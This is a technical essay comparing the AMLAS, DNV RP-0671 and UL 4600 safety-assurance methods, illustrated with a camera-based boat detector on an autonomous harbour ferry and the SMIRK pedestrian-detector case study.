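The AMLAS data requirements overlap with the four data claims suggested earlier for the ferry. Completeness and balance together resemble the claim about coverage. AMLAS addresses separation by requiring the team to keep development, internal test and verification data apart and to hide the verification data from the developers. It addresses traceability through its data generation log.

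The team must also justify in writing why data that meet these requirements are sufficient to train a model that meets the model requirements. If the supplier requires the detector to work with spray on the lens but has no data requirement about spray, the team should notice the mismatch when writing the justification, before anyone trains a model. RP-0497 calls for data criteria suited to the intended use, but its public scope statement describes no such step-by-step link between data and model requirements. However, DNV's practices also assess the organisation that looks after the data and the sensor system that produces them.

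Completeness quickly becomes impractical. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a system that reads 43 types of road sign in seven kinds of weather, at seven times of day and with eight degrees of obstruction, which makes 43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856 combinations. They accept that most practical systems cannot cover everything, and ask the team to identify the gaps and explain why those gaps do not undermine the safety case. The ferry's owner could accept such a gap if a lookout takes over in the conditions that are not covered.

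### From the data to evidence

In Stage 4 of AMLAS, the supplier trains several versions of the detector and uses the internal test data to select one. If one version misses fewer boats and another raises fewer false alarms, the choice affects safety, so the development log has to explain it. RP-0510 also covers the development process, and an assessor could use the log as evidence for both methods.

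Stage 5 requires at least one independent verification activity for every requirement. The people who collect the verification data should look for realistic ways to make the model fail, so Paterson and colleagues allow these data to over-represent difficult cases. This helps to find weaknesses, but it makes the data a poor measure of the miss rate in operation. The detector described earlier misses 40% of small boats against a low sun and no other vessels, which gives it a miss rate of 0.8% in the harbour. If such boats made up half the verification encounters, it would miss 20% of vessels.

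The ferry's supplier therefore needs a deliberately difficult set of encounters for finding failures and a representative set for testing the 1% claim. Like DNV's public descriptions, AMLAS leaves the team to justify how many encounters are enough. Its requirement for independence resembles RP-0671's requirements on the objectivity of knowledge.

The team can also try formal verification, which proves mathematically that a model has a given property. For example, a proof might show that simulated fog of any degree up to a set limit never changes the model's answer for any image in the verification set. Testing cannot cover every degree of fog. However, Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that the techniques do not yet work on networks as large as many used in industry, and the simulated fog must also resemble real fog.

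In Stage 6, the supplier installs the detector on the ferry. A small onboard computer may need a compressed version of the model with less precise parameters. Compression can reduce performance, so the supplier has to repeat the verification tests on the ferry's own hardware. The system must also monitor whether the assumptions behind the safety case still hold. In an example from the 2021 guidance, a car returns control to its driver when the light falls below a set level. The ferry could use a visibility meter to decide when to hand over control in the same way.

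Both methods continue after release. Paterson and colleagues distinguish online monitoring of the component from offline reviews of whether the requirements are still suitable. They cite an AI system for diagnosing prostate cancer whose developers had to revisit the original hazard analysis after a new hazard emerged during deployment. The system could correctly detect cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue. Paterson and colleagues still list continuous assurance as future work for AMLAS, whereas DNV made it a central principle of RP-0671 from the start.

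### Using the methods together

AMLAS gives the ferry's supplier more direct help than DNV's public material, because it specifies which documents to produce and how each one supports the argument. RP-0671 can include matters that AMLAS does not cover. These include claims the owner might want to make, such as that the detector saves fuel or that its recordings do not identify passers-by, and ethical objections like the kayaker's.

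RP-0671 is also better suited to systems with parts from several suppliers. AMLAS describes how a component fits into a larger system, but its patterns cover one component at a time. DNV's assurance contracts connect the detector to the planner and the rest of the ferry.

The ferry's supplier could combine the methods by submitting an AMLAS safety case as its assurance module under RP-0671. The top-level claim of the AMLAS case would become the guarantee in the detector's contract, and the operating conditions would become the contract's assumptions. There appears to be no public example of this, but the two structures fit together well enough to make it worth trying.

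### A complete case for a pedestrian detector

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete AMLAS safety case for the camera detector in SMIRK, an experimental emergency braking system for cars that runs only in a simulator. The team chose very easy conditions: a rural road on a clear day, no other traffic, a top speed of 70 kilometres per hour and at most one pedestrian.

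SMIRK's radar first checks for an object that the car would hit within four seconds. A neural network then checks whether the camera image shows a pedestrian. If it does, a second network compares the image with the training data and rejects it if it differs too much. This filter is meant to stop the car from braking for objects such as traffic cones. Finally, simple rules check whether the result is physically plausible. If it is, the car brakes.

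The team generated all its images in the simulator, with eight human figures and five simple shapes. It used different figures for training, internal testing and verification, and engineers from a separate company ran the verification. A matrix showed which data requirements supported each requirement on the detector, such as the limit on missed pedestrians.

| Measure on the verification images | Limit | Detector alone | With the filter |
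|---|---|---|---|
| Images within 50 m in which it missed a pedestrian | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |

The detector needed the filter to meet the limit on false detections, but the filter made it miss pedestrians almost 18 times as often. More than 90% of the extra misses involved the only adult man in the verification images, a construction worker. The training data contained no construction workers, so the filter may have treated him as unfamiliar. Borg and colleagues also programmed SMIRK to keep rejecting any object it had already rejected, even if later images looked normal.

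A similar filter on the ferry could reduce false alarms from glare, but it might also reject a new type of boat, such as the black tour boats in the earlier example. The ferry would then ignore a vessel that its detector had correctly found.

The verification set contained 208,884 images, but its pedestrian images came from only 1,848 simulated walks by three figures. The number of images is therefore weak evidence of how SMIRK would handle a wider variety of people.

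The team also tested the whole system in 25 scenarios with pedestrians. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all of them, but the car still hit the pedestrian in two because the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres away. These two runs counted as successes, since the safety requirement was to brake when a collision was imminent. In another 13 scenarios, with simple shapes on a collision course, the car never braked unnecessarily.

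Borg and colleagues found that even these easy conditions led to a large safety case. They also concluded that simulated data are a particularly weak source of non-pedestrian examples. Cubes and cones are a poor substitute for the variety of objects on a real road, as they would be for waves, buoys and birds in a harbour.

### Maritime and other applications

No one appears to have published an AMLAS case for a ship's detector. The closest maritime work is *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021), which concerns an autonomous underwater vehicle that inspects structures such as wind turbines and then docks by itself. The study analyses hazards and possible chains of failure, and discusses how to derive a numerical safety target for the whole vehicle. The ferry's owner needs the same kind of target, but underwater docking gives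 little evidence about how well a camera detects boats.

Researchers have used AMLAS more widely on land and in the air. Paterson and colleagues applied it in full to a wildfire alert system, where the two main hazards were missing a real fire and reporting a false one. Another team applied it to software that recommends treatment for sepsis. The team found the first two stages especially difficult because doctors, safety engineers and developers had to work out together what counted as unsafe treatment. A ferry's crew and its camera supplier may face a similar problem, since they probably have different ideas of what it means for a detector to work.

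### The requirements AMLAS takes from outside

The first AMLAS pattern includes the explicit assumption that someone has correctly identified the system's safety requirements. If the ferry's hazard analysis overlooked kayaks, the supplier could complete all six stages with excellent evidence, and the ferry could still hit a kayaker.

AMLAS reduces this risk by requiring the team to analyse the model's outputs for new ways it could fail and report any they find to those responsible for the whole system. A supplier that noticed kayaks in its images might raise the question, but somebody has to notice them first, and the supplier has no authority to change the ferry's requirements.

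Paterson and colleagues therefore say users should combine AMLAS with guidance on the wider system. York's own companion method, Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE), adds guidance on safety assessment and testing of the whole system, and on building the overall safety case. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) proposes an extension to Stage 8 of SACE, which covers verification.

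For the ferry, either SACE or RP-0671 could help the owner justify the 30-second stopping time, the 300-metre distance and the tolerable miss rate before the supplier starts on AMLAS. SACE fits more naturally with AMLAS if the owner cares only about safety, since the same university developed both. RP-0671 is preferable if privacy or conflicts between stakeholders also matter. In either case, someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable, because AMLAS cannot determine that.

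### Completed patterns and weak evidence

Paterson and colleagues recognise that reusing a safety argument in the wrong setting can be dangerous. This is partly why they recommend explicit patterns, which separate the reusable structure from the details of one system. However, a supplier could fill in every placeholder in a pattern, produce all the artefacts and still have poor evidence.

Their own stop-sign example, which is only illustrative, shows how easily this can happen. One data requirement is to have equal numbers of every road sign. The dataset has too few signs warning of particular wild animals, so the team merges them into one class to balance the numbers. This is reasonable if the car responds to all of them in the same way. But if the ferry's supplier merged kayaks, rowing boats and dinghies into "small craft", the totals could look balanced even if there were hardly any images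 of kayaks.

SMIRK provides a more serious example. It requires that the detector miss a pedestrian in at most one image in 99% of sequences of five images, so at most 1% of sequences may contain two or more misses. In verification, 2.3% did with the filter switched on, but the results table gives the limit as 3% and marks the requirement as met. One of the two limits may be a mistake, and the detector without the filter would pass under either. But as written, the safety case has every artefact in place and still reports a failed requirement as met.

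Defenders of patterns can answer that this error is easy to find because the case is complete. AMLAS requires the team to write down both the requirement and the result, and Borg and colleagues published them. A less structured report might have omitted the requirement. Patterns also require a justification where teams are most tempted to skip one, such as for the choice of data requirements.

This reply is convincing if somebody competent checks the evidence. The four conditions for strong knowledge that DNV's researchers proposed would be a useful supplement, because they concern the quality of the evidence. An independent reviewer could apply them to every solution in the ferry's diagram.

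## Comparison with UL 4600

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, is a closer counterpart to RP-0671 than AMLAS is, because it covers the whole vehicle. AMLAS takes the safety requirements for the whole ferry as given. UL, an American safety organisation, developed UL 4600 with Edge Case Research, a company that specialises in autonomous systems.

The first edition of UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020) used light road vehicles as its main example. UL expected many of the provisions to suit other machines but did not try to cover those machines fully. UL published the third and current edition, which has 291 pages, on 17 March 2023 (UL, 2023). According to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023), the standard now covers autonomous trucks too. UL's *Intent and key principles* mentions mining,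 farming and light drones as other applications, but not ships. Anyone who registers can read the standard online for free.

The scope statement in UL 4600, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), assumes the vehicle operates without human supervision. The standard covers people who maintain the vehicle or meet it in traffic, but not how well a person supervises it. It would therefore suit a ferry that crosses by itself, but if the crew decide when to brake, much of what keeps passengers safe is outside its scope.

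The scope is broad in other ways. UL uses the word "item" for whatever the safety case covers, because safety may depend on infrastructure and services outside the vehicle. If the ferry relied on a radar station on shore, that station would be part of the item.

### Clauses and prompts

*Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger et al., 2024) describes how UL 4600 is structured. Chapters 5 to 17 set out what the safety case has to contain. Each chapter consists of numbered clauses, which contain prompts, or more detailed points for the team to address. UL classifies each prompt as mandatory, required, highly recommended, recommended or a pitfall. The first four run from binding to advisory, and a pitfall is a known mistake.

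*Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) quotes UL 4600 as offering criteria for judging whether a safety case is acceptable. An assessor therefore judges the argument that the vehicle is safe, and two ferries with quite different sensors could both conform.

UL 4600 leaves the acceptable level of risk to whoever writes the safety case. According to *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), the standard defines "safe" as having an acceptable remaining risk as defined by the safety case, and "acceptable" as sufficient to achieve the overall risk set in the same case. RP-0671 does not set an acceptable level of risk either.

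UL 4600 highly recommends adding up the risks, which prevents the common mistake of judging each one only on its own. Suppose the ferry's team finds 20 hazards and accepts one serious accident in 200 years from each (invented numbers). Each risk looks small, but together they allow one serious accident every ten years.

### Perception, machine learning and operating conditions

According to UL's summary, the standard covers validation of any function based on machine learning, and the reliability of the hardware and software needed for learning and sensing. Section 8 contains the requirements on sensors and object tracking, and the second edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2022), revised both. The standard also covers physical damage to sensors and foreseeable misuse.

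For the ferry, the team would have to argue that the camera can resolve a small boat at 300 metres, that the detector recognises it, and that the system keeps tracking it. UL 4600 does not mandate any technology or set performance criteria, so the team would still have to derive the 1% limit on missed vessels from its own analysis of the ferry.

UL 4600 calls the operating conditions the operational design domain. According to *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, the standard's long prompt lists encourage teams to consider exceptional aspects of this domain. The safety case also has to address what happens when the vehicle leaves this domain. If a claim applies only with visibility above 1 km, the ferry's team would therefore also have to argue that the ferry detects haze and slows down or stops.

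AMLAS gives more direct guidance on the learned component, but UL 4600 is more useful for finding issues that a team working only on the detector would miss.

### Safety performance indicators

UL 4600 has its own way to feed experience back into the safety case, the safety performance indicator (SPI). An SPI is a measurement with a threshold, attached to a particular claim in the case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, that claim is in doubt. The number of hours the ferry has sailed is not an SPI, because no claim depends on it.

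Lagging indicators count harm and incidents that have already happened, while leading indicators are meant to give a warning beforehand. UL 4600 does not accept a set that consists only of lagging indicators. The ferry's owner could use these two leading indicators, with invented thresholds:

| | Missed vessels | Closing speed |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Vessels with transmitters still unreported at 300 m, over ten days | Closing speed of each vessel at 300 m, measured by radar |
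| Threshold | Nine or more out of 400 | Any speed above 10 metres per second |
| Claim affected | At most 1% of vessels are unreported at 300 m | No vessel and ferry approach each other faster than 10 metres per second |
| Result of a breach | The claim is in serious doubt | The claim is false |
| First response | Slow down and examine the recordings | Slow down and recalculate the warning distance |

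The first indicator is the alarm for missed vessels described earlier. A detector that just meets the 1% limit would still trigger it in about 2% of ten-day periods. Because the measurement depends partly on chance, it is too strong to treat any breach as a violation of the claim, as Ratiu and colleagues do.

The second claim allows no exceptions, so one reliable measurement of 12 metres per second disproves it. At that speed the ferry needs 12 × 30 = 360 metres of warning, so the argument that it can stop in time also fails. The claim about the detector still stands, so the owner knows to change the ferry's speed or the required distance rather than investigate the detector.

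UL 4600 refers to SPIs in many places outside the section devoted to them. The table gives some of the provisions that Ratiu and colleagues list, with examples for the ferry.

| Provision | Status | On the ferry |
|---|---|---|
| Use SPIs to support evidence about things that are hard to reproduce | Required | Keep checking performance in unusual light |
| Use metrics to evaluate safety culture | Highly recommended | Count how often the crew switch off an alarm without recording why |
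| Compare what leading metrics predicted with what lagging metrics show | Highly recommended | Check whether missed vessels really lead to near misses at the expected rate |
| Link SPI data to the version that produced them | Mandated | Count misses separately for each version of the detector |
| Consider whether a software update calls for new SPIs | Required | Review the thresholds after retraining |

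The link to versions matters when the owner tries a new detector on one of five ferries, because the fleet's total could hide a bad version, as it could a dirty lens.

An indicator can also look fine when its claim is false, for example if the detector mainly misses boats without transmitters. Ratiu and colleagues argue that a large safety case has too many claims for each to have an indicator, and that a warning may come too late for anyone to respond. They propose "meta-SPIs", which monitor the indicators themselves. One records any loss that occurred without a warning from a lower-level indicator.

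That meta-SPI provides information only after an accident. Another detects when an indicator near the top of the argument is breached but none below it is. The ferry's owner could use emergency stops as the higher-level indicator. If they became more common while missed vessels and closing speeds stayed within their limits, the owner would know that something important was not being measured.

### Five differences from RP-0671

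| Point | UL 4600 | RP-0671 |
|---|---|---|
| What the team must argue | That the item is acceptably safe without human supervision | Whatever claims the stakeholders' interests call for, including privacy |
| Who checks | The developer and an independent assessor | Each actor assures its own part, under requirements on the objectivity of knowledge |
| How known pitfalls enter | Through graded lists of prompts | Through analysis of this system, its stakeholders and its risks |
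| How field data return | Through SPIs attached to claims | Through reviews of the claims after changes or new monitoring data |
| What counts as conformance | A safety case that satisfies the clauses | An assurance process that satisfies the practice's requirements |

RP-0671 is better suited to a crewed ferry because it describes the crew as part of the system. UL 4600 covers more of the organisation behind the vehicle, including its safety culture and engineering processes, whereas RP-0671 leaves the assurance of organisations to other documents.

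UL 4600 is more explicit about independent checking than DNV's public descriptions of RP-0671. It calls for an independent assessment in addition to the developer's own "self-assessment" (called "self-audit" until 2022). DNV sells a third-party audit, the *AI vendor capability assessment*, but it uses interviews and documents to assess the supplier's capability, not a particular detector. With either document, the ferry's owner should ask who pays the assessor and whether the assessor has seen the test recordings.

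DNV and UL 4600 differ less on field data than the table suggests. HSToday's *Foundations for Achieving Trustworthy AI Outlined in New Research*, a report on DNV's 2026 position paper, mentions real-time monitoring, regular updates to the evidence and repeated evaluation of risks. An owner who followed this advice might well develop something like SPIs. UL 4600 still makes it harder to collect data that nobody uses, because it requires someone to name the claim and the threshold.

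As with RP-0671, conformance to UL 4600 indicates little about how safe the ferry is. UL describes the standard's requirements as necessary but "possibly not sufficient" for an acceptably complete safety case.

### Why a long list helps, and how weak evidence can satisfy it

A team can analyse only the hazards it has thought of. A list written by people with experience of other vehicles and accidents can include hazards the team has never encountered. Philip Koopman, the principal author of UL 4600, gives this as the reason for the standard's length in Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. He explains that developers need to act only on the items that matter for their vehicle, and that the list is there to stop them from missing one.

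UL 4600 covers people who are not operating the vehicle, so using it for the ferry could help the team identify the kayaker, whom the original claim left out. The team would then have to account for her or explain why it had not. The team should also identify her through RP-0671's stakeholder analysis, but only if someone remembers that kayakers use the harbour.

The list does much less to ensure that the answers are good. A supplier could respond to every prompt about perception by citing its test on 6,000 video frames, and an inattentive assessor might not notice that all the frames came from ten encounters. A long list may make weak answers more likely, since a team with hundreds of prompts has less time for each. The prompts also came mainly from road vehicles, so a ferry team that answers them all may wrongly believe it has covered everything.

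*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) explains why a checklist needs an explicit argument to accompany it. An auditor can check that a company has produced every document a conventional safety standard requires, but why those documents show that the product is safe remains implicit. This works as long as products resemble those the standard was written for.

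That resemblance does not hold for AI. Adler and Klaes note that the most demanding conventional safety level allows a function to fail once in every 10,000 to 100,000 times it is needed. Learned classifiers commonly err once in every 10 to 1,000 times, even when developers follow normal good practice. The ferry's limit of one missed vessel in 100 is a hundred times looser than that safety level's most lenient figure. Following a checklist of development steps will not make up so large a difference, so the team has to base its safety argument on the lookout, the low speed and the rest of the ferry.

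UL 4600's main advantage over an ordinary checklist is that it requires a safety argument. The assessor must still judge whether the evidence for that argument is good.

### Safety cases for vessels

There appears to be no published UL 4600 safety case for a ship. *Safety engineering approaches and system analysis methods for autonomous mobile machinery* (Tiusanen, Malm and colleagues, 2021) discusses the standard in connection with container-handling machines in ports, which work on the quay and not on ships.

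The closest maritime work uses arguments of the same general kind. *ACCESS* (2024) develops part of an assurance case for an autonomous underwater vehicle, and describes a structured case as vital for explaining the software's behaviour to non-specialists. The National Oceanography Centre, a British research body, takes part in a working group with regulators on such vehicles.

McGeorge and Glomsrud single out UL 4600 as particularly relevant to their work on the autonomous ferry because it requires an assurance case for the system's whole life. Such a case covers at least as much as the single argument they had to abandon, so a shipbuilder would probably have to divide the case into modules from the start.

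In the University of York thesis *Socio-Technical Considerations for the Maritime Autonomous Infrastructure*, Twomey (2025) proposes a safety argument that covers the ship and its control centre, communication links and port services. This scope resembles UL 4600's broad definition of an item. Twomey works through four cases: navigation lights, anchoring, a fire in the control centre and a loss of situational awareness.

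### Taking a road standard to sea

Some of the changes concern the surroundings. Twomey points out that software that recognises objects from a car does not have to cope with waves that hide other vessels, or with salt and ice on the lens. A faulty car can usually stop somewhere safe and wait for help, but a ship may be days from land. Even in the harbour, a stopped ferry drifts and may block other traffic. Ships also last about 30 years, so the safety case has to allow for the detector's computer becoming obsolete long before the ship is retired.

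The collision regulations create a different problem because they rely on judgement. Rule 6 requires a "safe speed" but gives no figure, and a testable claim needs one. The ferry's team could define it as a speed that lets the ferry stop within the distance at which it reliably detects vessels. If spray reduced that distance to 240 metres and stopping still took 30 seconds, the closing speed could be at most 240/30 = 8 metres per second. This interpretation is reasonable, but a court or flag state might not accept it, so the safety case should state it as an assumption.

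SPIs also work best with large fleets. A fleet of 1,000 robotaxis that each pass 300 pedestrians a day would have 300,000 encounters daily. One ferry that meets ten vessels a day would need about 82 years to have as many. Owners of sister ships could pool their data, but a camera mounted two metres higher or a different harbour may make the results hard to compare. The ferry will therefore have to rely more on trials and simulations, and its SPIs will react more slowly.

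One response is to rely less on estimated probabilities. RBAT, a risk assessment method commissioned by the European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA), adapts ideas from the car industry to maritime practice. It considers how bad the worst outcome could be and how effective the safeguards are, instead of multiplying a probability by a consequence. Assessors therefore don't have to invent an accident rate for a new type of ferry, but they still have to judge whether the lookout is an effective safeguard.

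Remote operators need separate claims because UL 4600 does not cover how well people supervise. The owner would have to argue that the operator notices an alarm in time, that the ferry can handle a link failure, and that somebody can regain control afterwards. Twomey adds that an operator who goes home after each shift may conceal declining fitness for duty for longer than an officer on a conventional ship, where colleagues are likely to notice.

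Conformance with UL 4600 does not replace the flag state's approval, and the ports a ship visits may make further demands. Twomey compares five classification societies and finds that they use different scales of autonomy and have different expectations about evidence, and that none prescribes how to structure the safety argument. UL 4600 could supply a common structure, but the owner should agree on it with the authorities before writing hundreds of pages of argument. International rules also leave much to governments. IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* comes with an invitation to apply it "as far as practicable" to autonomous ships under 500 gross tonnage.

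### One safety case from three methods

The ferry's owner could combine RP-0671, AMLAS and UL 4600 without writing three safety cases. UL allows developers to follow other safety standards alongside UL 4600. RP-0671 would provide the overall structure, AMLAS the argument about the detector, and UL 4600 the SPIs and a check for omissions.

The owner would start with the stakeholders and a model of the ferry, then write contracts between its parts. The assurance modules would mirror the ferry's architecture, as McGeorge and Glomsrud advise.

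The contracts would also provide the system safety requirements that AMLAS takes as inputs. Twomey expects the shipping industry to have difficulty supplying these requirements. The owner and the authorities would still have to agree on the acceptable risk.

Next, the team would go through UL 4600's prompts using the model of the ferry. For each prompt, they would record which claim addresses it or why it does not apply. A prompt without an answer would lead to a new claim or a change to the ferry. The supplier would then build the detector's module with AMLAS, and the owner would attach SPIs to the most important claims and assumptions.

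Adler and Klaes describe a similar arrangement, in which a manufacturer builds its case from its suppliers' cases. Any assumption that no other component can satisfy becomes a limit on how people may use the product. For example, if an infrared camera detects workers by their body heat, the factory may have to restrict what they wear. Similarly, the detector needs 1 km of visibility, which would limit when the ferry may sail.

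Most of the documents would then serve all three methods:

| Document, written once | RP-0671 | AMLAS | UL 4600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the ferry and its operating conditions | System model and contract assumptions | Input to scoping | Item and operational design domain |
| Hazard analysis | Source of requirements and claims | Source of the detector's safety requirements | Risk assessment |
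| Records of images and labels | Evidence in the detector's module | Data management | Evidence on machine learning |
| Report on test encounters | Evidence for the detector's guarantee | Model verification | Evidence on perception |
| Log of missed vessels and closing speeds | Reason to review a claim | Check on deployment assumptions | SPI data |

Each claim should also be stated in only one place and referenced everywhere else. Otherwise someone might change the warning distance to 330 metres in the hazard analysis and leave it at 300 in the detector's module. One person needs the authority to keep the whole case consistent. The owner would probably employ that person, because no supplier is responsible for the entire ferry.

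While a lookout remains on the bridge, the owner should say that they used UL 4600 as a checklist and not claim conformance, because the standard is written for systems that operate without human supervision. For a detector that only draws boxes on a screen, even the checklist may be more than the risk justifies, and a short RP-0671 argument with an AMLAS module would probably be enough.

Sharing documents saves work, but a mistake in one affects every argument that relies on it. If the labellers overlooked 20 small boats, the test report would overstate the detector's performance, and the same report would support the detector's guarantee, the AMLAS verification and the answer to UL 4600's prompts on perception. An assessor who saw it cited three times might count it as three pieces of evidence, so the case should show that there was only one test.
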